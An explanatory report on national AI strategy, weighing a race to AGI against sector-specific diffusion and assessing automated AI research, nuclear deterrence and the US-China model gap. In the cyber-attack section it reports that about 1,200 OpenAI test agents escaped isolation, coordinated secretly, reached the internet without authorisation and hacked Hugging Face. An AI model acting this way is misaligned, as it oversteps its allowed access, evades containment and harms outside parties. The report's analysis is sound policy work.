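# Racing for AGI or Building Sector-Specific AI: National Strategy and the Fragility of Winning a Race to Superintelligence

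## The choice between racing for AGI and putting AI to work in sectors

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence and how to achieve it. Governments and their advisers disagree about the goal. Some want their country to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the thinking that people do, because they expect the first state that builds it to dominate the others. Others think such dominance would be hard to achieve and that pursuing it would be dangerous. They expect power to come from using AI in factories, laboratories, public services and armed forces. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which have the strongest AI programmes, but any government that buys, builds or regulates AI ends up taking some position on this choice.

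### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though writers differ on how capable those humans must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AI with the most competent humans, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares it with a well-educated adult. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There is no undisputed example of AGI. The best-known candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The company says the model likely marks the onset of AGI, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026).

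Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sets a more concrete standard in an essay summarised in the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026). He says a superintelligence would reliably beat large teams of specialists at work that takes people years. No system is accepted as having met that standard. Genewein also thinks running AGI faster and in many more copies might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence. If he is right, the step from AGI to ASI could be short. Writers on strategy often treat the two as a single goal.

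Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. A narrow system can still be highly capable because, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, generality and ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate.

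Sector-specific AI is AI used in a particular industry, service or military function, whatever kind of model it runs on. For example, a hospital might summarise patient records with a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available. This use is sector-specific, but the model is not narrow AI, because it could also write software or draft a contract. The spread of such uses through an economy or a military is called diffusion.

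A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. No state has one today. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls much the same thing a "decisive military advantage" and adds that ASI could provide it only by undermining rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

### Three choices in one phrase

A government that frames its strategy as a choice between AGI and narrow AI combines three decisions: which systems to build (general or narrow), where to put money and attention (the frontier or diffusion), and how urgently to act.

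The hospital example shows that choosing where to spend is separate from choosing which kind of system to use. Its health ministry has put money into diffusion, but the system it is diffusing is a general one. Firms also commonly use general models for sector-specific work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to frontier models per active business user grew 3.5 times, while requests to all models grew 1.4 times. Technical departments rely on frontier models most, but administrators and salespeople use them too. The data cover only OpenAI's own customers, so they don't show how many firms prefer a narrow system from another provider.

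The two budgets are also less opposed than they look, because better frontier models seem to help diffusion. OpenAI compared 19 kinds of department and found that frontier use tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of professional tasks. The correlation was a modest 0.34, so many other things matter too.

On the other hand, a country can reach the frontier and spread very little of the technology through its economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints might keep an AGI-level system inside the organisation that built it for some time. Something similar already happens on a small scale. OpenAI says its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.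 Conversely, Katzke and Futerman allow that a state might profit from spreading AGI through its economy without having led its development, and that several superhuman narrow systems might together bring similar economic benefits.

Urgency is also a separate question, because people who care about diffusion can be in as much of a hurry as people who care about AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country able to integrate new technology into war-fighting most rapidly and effectively wins. He wanted to rush adoption. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. People can also want very general systems without wanting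 them fast. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer slow and cooperative development.

The three choices do become one for a strategist who believes that superintelligence is near and that the first state to have it will dominate. On that view, narrow tools are a distraction, diffusion can wait and speed matters more than almost anything else. A strategist who doesn't hold both beliefs has to argue for each choice separately. A government could, for instance, try to keep a broad technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman described this as the dominant view in US politics at the end of 2024.

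### Four positions

Most participants in the debate hold some version of one of these:

1. Race to AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that those who have superintelligence will wield complete dominance over those who don't, so the United States and its allies must get there before China.
2. Lead in diffusion. David Sacks, while he was White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. On this view exports and adoption decide the contest.
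3. Hedge across both. A government pays for frontier research and for adoption together, so that it loses less if it has misjudged AGI. Jan Krikke, a journalist writing in Asia Times, holds a lopsided version: adoption, infrastructure and training should lead American strategy, and frontier research should continue without defining it.
4. Restrain general systems and build narrow tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Close the Gates* that humanity can choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. That choice leaves room for powerful systems with a limited purpose.

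Aschenbrenner and Aguirre both think superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Sacks and Krikke differ from both on a more basic point, since neither builds his strategy around a single decisive machine. Much of the public argument overlooks these differences. Evidence that AGI would be powerful does not settle the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Aguirre, because both already accept it. Evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous will not persuade someone who doubts that it is coming.

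### From China's 2017 plan to the call for a "Manhattan Project"

According to Transformer, American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. US technology and defence circles noticed at once. The idea of a rival AGI project was already circulating. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch.

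In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. These proposals sought a broad lead in AI and its military use. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

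After ChatGPT came out the following month, three ideas caught on in Washington policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" became one of the most widely read statements of these ideas. It called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing infrastructure and energy to beat China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Over seven years, prominent American bodies had gone from fearing the loss of a general lead in a technology to fearing the loss of a race for one particular kind of system.

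Writing a month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for a Manhattan-style project was gaining influence but had not yet significantly shaped US military and industrial policy. Transformer attributes the idea's spread in large part to money. Companies used the race to argue for contracts and against regulation, and Aschenbrenner went on to launch a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The commercial motive is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it does not make them false, and Transformer grants that some advocates sincerely believe them.

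### How capable AI is in late 2026, and whether it is AGI

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do expert work in some fields and stumble in others. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 together with Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits them with designing three working electronic devices from scratch, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewriting it so that a computer can check each step) in 30 hours. The same month, OpenAI announced its new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила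 флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). These claims all come from the companies that make the models. Scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra give some idea of the unevenness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, but the mathematics score alone would not lead a reader to expect the two lower ones.

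Some people conclude from this record that AGI is here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of Astra's release, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already counted as AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

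Others go further and announce superintelligence. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician said he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in collaboration with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still cannot master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. A proof this important needs independent checking before anyone builds on it. Even if it holds up, LeCun's objection stands, because superintelligence as defined above covers nearly all cognitive tasks, and proving a theorem is only one of them.

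Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey predates every system discussed here except the earliest language models, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since.

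Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators", is the best-known proponent of the view that AGI is far off. In an October 2025 lecture described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he argued that the gains from more data and computing power were already fading. Results since then fit poorly with that claim, but they leave open whether this kind of system can ever be general in the way he means. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before it was fashionable, objects instead that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn what it knows.

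This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "AGI" means. *A Definition of AGI* adapts test batteries that psychologists use on people, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model of August 2025, at 57%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-5 got full marks on some abilities and zero on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) names long-term memory storage as a prominent gap in systems of that generation. A system with such a gap is not AGI under the test-based definition, but under a purely economic one the gap matters only if it stops the system from doing the job. Earlier in 2026, Huang had already declared AGI achieved by a far looser standard still, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

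No generally accepted test for AGI exists, so an announcement that it has been achieved is unlikely to end the argument. This is awkward for any government whose strategy depends on the date of AGI, because its rivals may think the date has passed or that there is no such date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition, which is why several leading companies tie their safety rules to specific capabilities rather than general intelligence. It also cites 2024 wargames in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

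## How being first is supposed to become lasting dominance

The case for racing is a chain of five claims. First, AI will take over the work of improving AI. Second, the country where this happens first will extend its lead over the others. Third, it will turn its better AI into weapons and wealth. Fourth, those weapons will become good enough to disarm a nuclear rival. Fifth, the lead will then become permanent, because no other state will be able to challenge it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Companies are already automating AI research, for example, but nobody has ever tried to disarm a nuclear power.

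### The argument at its strongest

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems follow about a year later. The country that owns them would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. If it put them to work on military research, it could make a century of advances in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years would be decisive. If there is an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI improves AI), he thinks a few months might be enough.

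He wants the United States and its allies to have that lead because he fears what China's leaders would do with it. They could impose their will on other countries, and a robotic army and police force programmed to obey one person would remove the risk of a coup or uprising at home. He doubts a treaty would hold, since each side would be too tempted to break it. He also says a comfortable lead would give the winner time to make its systems safe.

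Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that AI's benefits depend on constitutional democracies prevailing and, according to Daily Maverick (2024), he wanted AI to give the West defences that nobody could breach. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies remain without a military equal, as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed that year. The physicist Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei calls this strategy the "entente". Tegmark argues that it would harm US security.

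In January 2026, Amodei presented the frightening version of the same idea in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines one state's military owning a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" while other states have nothing comparable, and he compares the resulting contest to a war between humans and mice.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat nuclear deterrence. Amodei is less sure. He says only that he can't be confident deterrence would survive, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

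### Is AI taking over AI research?

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so the company also tracks how much of its research and development (R&D) AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company measured the share itself, and humans direct the remaining three-quarters or so more closely.

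Whether progress has sped up matters more for a race. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, investigated this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, using test scores for unreleased models, data on compute, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Growth in compute did not explain the speed-up.

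This is probably the best evidence for the racing argument so far, because outsiders produced it. But Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

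A doubling of pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. For that, progress has to keep speeding itself up without more human researchers or more computing power. The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. Their model has two feedback loops:

- Existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones. This can help, since new ideas build on old ones, but it can also hurt, since researchers use up the easy ideas first.
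- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

They measure each effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability), C the AI's capabilities and D the rate at which researchers improve A. Progress accelerates by itself when

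E(D, A) + E(D, C) × E(C, A) > 1

E(D, A) is the percentage change in D when A rises by 1%, and the other terms are defined the same way. If the sum is below 1, growth gradually dies out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, E(D, A) has been well below 1, so the loop through AI capabilities has to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on this condition, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks the ability of AI models. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. A 15% gain per point would then nearly double research productivity, roughly enough to keep the process going, while a 9% gain would raise it by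 a little under half.

The 9% is a back-of-the-envelope estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. According to the paper, there is also ample evidence that the figure has been rising. So the estimate suggests that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, but it is a poor guide to whether it will begin next year.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen once AI did all of the research. Progress would speed up if r, the return to research effort, were above 1 and fade if it were below. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

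Other obstacles may well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Training runs can take three months or more, and a few tasks that AI can't do might also delay everything else. Chan and colleagues think these obstacles could be overcome but call the evidence mixed. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. A runaway process is a serious possibility, but it has not been established.

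### Would the leader pull away?

Faster progress makes a lead of the same length worth more. At ten times today's pace, a country six months ahead would have systems five years ahead by today's standards. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, six months would equal about eleven months of progress at the earlier pace, a useful but much smaller lead.

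Amodei makes the stronger claim that the leader might keep extending its lead until others could hardly catch up, because each generation of AI can help design the next. But a follower can use the same feedback loop once its own models are good enough. The gap in time will widen only if the leader gains something the follower won't gain at the same stage, such as much more compute or a way of holding the follower back. The leader will also be the first to face any diminishing returns, and rivals may copy or steal what it has built. Self-improving AI therefore makes a lead more valuable but doesn't guarantee that it will grow.

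The leader may also be further ahead in some capabilities than in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that the economy needs. AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms while getting better at other work much more slowly. A country could then have an enormous lead on the tests that AI companies use and a smaller one in designing aircraft or running factories.

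### Weapons and wealth

Aschenbrenner's main example of technological superiority is the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition with similar numbers of troops and tanks destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies like guided munitions, sensors and stealth.

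The example shows that a lead of that size can decide a conventional war. But the coalition fought with equipment it had already built in large numbers and trained people to use. If a superintelligence designed better equipment in an afternoon, someone would still have to manufacture it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the manufacturing. He expects them to multiply quickly, with the economy growing by tens of percent a year, until the leader can produce billions of drones. His argument therefore depends on an industrial explosion as well as an intelligence explosion, unless the leader can win with software or a small number of new weapons.

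James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that ideas would become military power so quickly. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), he points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people with different goals. A military then has to make thousands more decisions before it can use the swarms in operations. Fearon thinks the greatest military advantage may go to whichever country works out how to use AGI to make its defence industry much more efficient, which would depend as much on its government and society as on its AI.

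The economic evidence so far also suggests that advances in AI are slow to produce economic gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives' expectations are a weak guide to what AGI would do, but they are far below Aschenbrenner's figure of tens of percent a year and the 10–20% that Amodei considers possible.

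Cyber attack is the best example for the racing side, because software needs no factory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on cyber tests, supposedly isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They did this without anyone first building a specialised weapon. A government that had ignored frontier models in favour of narrow tools would have missed a capability that matters for its security.

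That falls well short of a decisive advantage. A technology company is an easier target than a military network with no outside connection, and a weapon is a liability if its agents attack targets nobody gave them. Chan and colleagues also note that defenders in cyberspace can work at the speed of AI, so defence might keep pace with attack. Still, Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal in the short run if its AI could disable an opponent's command systems while finding every intrusion into its own.

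AGI might also change the balance of power without producing any new weapon. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out five mechanisms in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026):

1. economic growth and productive capacity
2. influence over the global information environment
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or loss of control
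5. downstream political effects

The argument for racing relies mostly on growth and military capabilities. A misaligned system could instead damage the country that built it.

Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than the alternatives. If ordinary software already schedules an army's supply deliveries well, an AGI that does it slightly better at a hundred times the cost adds no power. He thinks applying AGI this way could sometimes prove unworkable. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to be extremely good at almost everything, and Stokes's argument doesn't refute that. But the claim that a state with AGI would have power over other states needs its own evidence.

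### Would nuclear deterrence fail?

A country that loses every conventional battle can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities, so the argument for racing has to rest on more than better tanks and drones. In a 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND listed five hard national security problems that AGI might pose. The best known is the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons" that give a decisive advantage to whoever has them first. The others are a shift in the global balance of power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that threaten global security by themselves, and strategic instability.

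Aschenbrenner suggests several ways superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines and mobile land-based missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country, locate its nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amodei adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. He also raises the possibility that a state could take over another with surveillance and propaganda alone, so the target would never have a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

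Fearon thinks it is nearly impossible for an attacker to escape retaliation, because it would need either a first strike that destroys practically all of its opponent's weapons or a practically perfect defence.

An attacker launching a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, and every sensor and missile would have to work. With a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, the attacker would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The real odds would also be unknown, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. AGI could run better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were right.

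The defender can make an attack even harder by using decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. Cyber attacks on command systems might work for a while, but the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

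A perfect missile defence looks even harder. The country with AGI would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and travel among decoys. Its enemy could also attack without missiles. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state might use the same routes for small nuclear devices. Russian worries about US missile defence already appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence would intercept.

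The main disagreement is about whether countermeasures need equally good AI. Amodei says they do, since ordinary defences would be no match for a country of geniuses. That is plausible for a battle between drone swarms, but much less so for the measures Fearon describes, most of which use current technology. Decoy launchers and disconnected computers would still be useful against a clever enemy, although a clever enough one would find ways round some of these measures.

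A better objection to Fearon is that countermeasures take time, and a government that didn't notice its submarines had become detectable might not start until it was too late. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that rushing to restore deterrence could be dangerous. But his countermeasures are available before anyone has AGI, so a worried nuclear power doesn't need to wait.

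Amodei argues as a defender, and a defender can reasonably worry about even a small chance that its deterrent will fail. An attacker would have to be nearly certain that the other side's deterrent will fail, because it could lose several cities if it is wrong. One can therefore believe both that AI gives defenders more reason to worry and that no sane leader would bet on having defeated nuclear deterrence. Fearon concedes that a superintelligence able to control minds on a large scale would change everything. He compares arguments that assume such powers to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If a superintelligence can be assumed to have any power, no policy can protect against it.

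### Would the advantage last?

Even a country that disarmed its rival would have to keep that rival from rearming. Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint and backed the deal with military power. He thinks the winner could similarly use its lead in superintelligence to enforce rules on everyone else.

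American dominance after 1991 is not an encouraging precedent for lasting dominance. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, when the United States had no military equal. Fearon notes that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces keep it quite safe from invasion, and America's huge military advantage has done little to make it disarm. Superintelligence might make monitoring easier and coercion more effective, but the leader would still have to be willing, for decades, to use force against any state that tried to catch up.

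### What dominance requires, and what a temporary lead requires

The route to lasting dominance over a nuclear-armed rival that Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe works only if all five claims are true. AI has to automate its own improvement strongly enough to set off an acceleration. The leader then has to get far ahead before others can follow, turn that gap into working weapons and production, neutralise the rival's nuclear forces, and stop the rival from recovering. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, and the nuclear claim probably deserves much less than 70%. A supporter of racing could reply that even a 5% chance of foreign domination is too high to ignore.

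A large but temporary advantage requires only a real lead in useful capabilities and a military or an economy that can exploit it before rivals adapt. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or the failure of nuclear deterrence. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks AI-enhanced targeting could likewise help China disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An enemy with a temporary advantage could conquer a state that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

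## How long a lead in AI lasts

A country with a temporary lead has to use it before its rivals catch up. On most measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 can do what the best American models could do four to eight months earlier. The gap has averaged about the same since 2023, even though American companies have far more computing power. Whether such a short lead could be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving.

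### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the gap between US and Chinese models with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. It takes the best Chinese model's score on a given day and works out how long it had been since the best US model scored no higher. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

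In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed, so comparing open models with closed ones covers many of the same companies as comparing Chinese models with US ones.

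*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, though DeepSeek's model did worse on a simulated attack on a company network. Open models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. An October 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

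Estimates of a lead can differ by half a year depending on the test used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested two months. The model scored 74% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Private tests are better evidence here because developers can't tune their models to them. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

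Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion, that the US-China performance gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best US model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The percentage is misleading, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores means anything. A 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5-mini, by about the same margin, although the mini model is quite a bit worse on some other tests. Two models can therefore be nearly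 tied on Arena, which measures which answers people like, and still differ a lot on harder work.

Other percentage estimates of the gap have similar problems. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Fable 5.2 had just come out.

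A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it measures only how long it took to match an older model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to reach that score.

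### How followers catch up

Followers can often copy what the leader had to discover. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals produced their own within months. Published papers and the knowledge that something can be done both help followers catch up. But Epoch AI points out that a follower still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and that leaders can copy followers' ideas too.

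A follower can also learn from the leader's models through distillation, which means sending a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a smaller one with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the follower still needs a reasonably large model. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold.

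American companies say Chinese rivals distill their models on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. That would explain the observed gap quite well, though the evidence on distillation is thin. Followers also save in other ways, such as by buying training data months later at a much lower price.

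Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who harvest answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data collected by 90–99%. Resellers in China bypass the restrictions by offering access through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and can run it to check that it works.

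Researchers can take ideas with them when they change employers, but so far this seems to have helped the United States more than China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Even a few researchers who return to China can matter a great deal, such as the head of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

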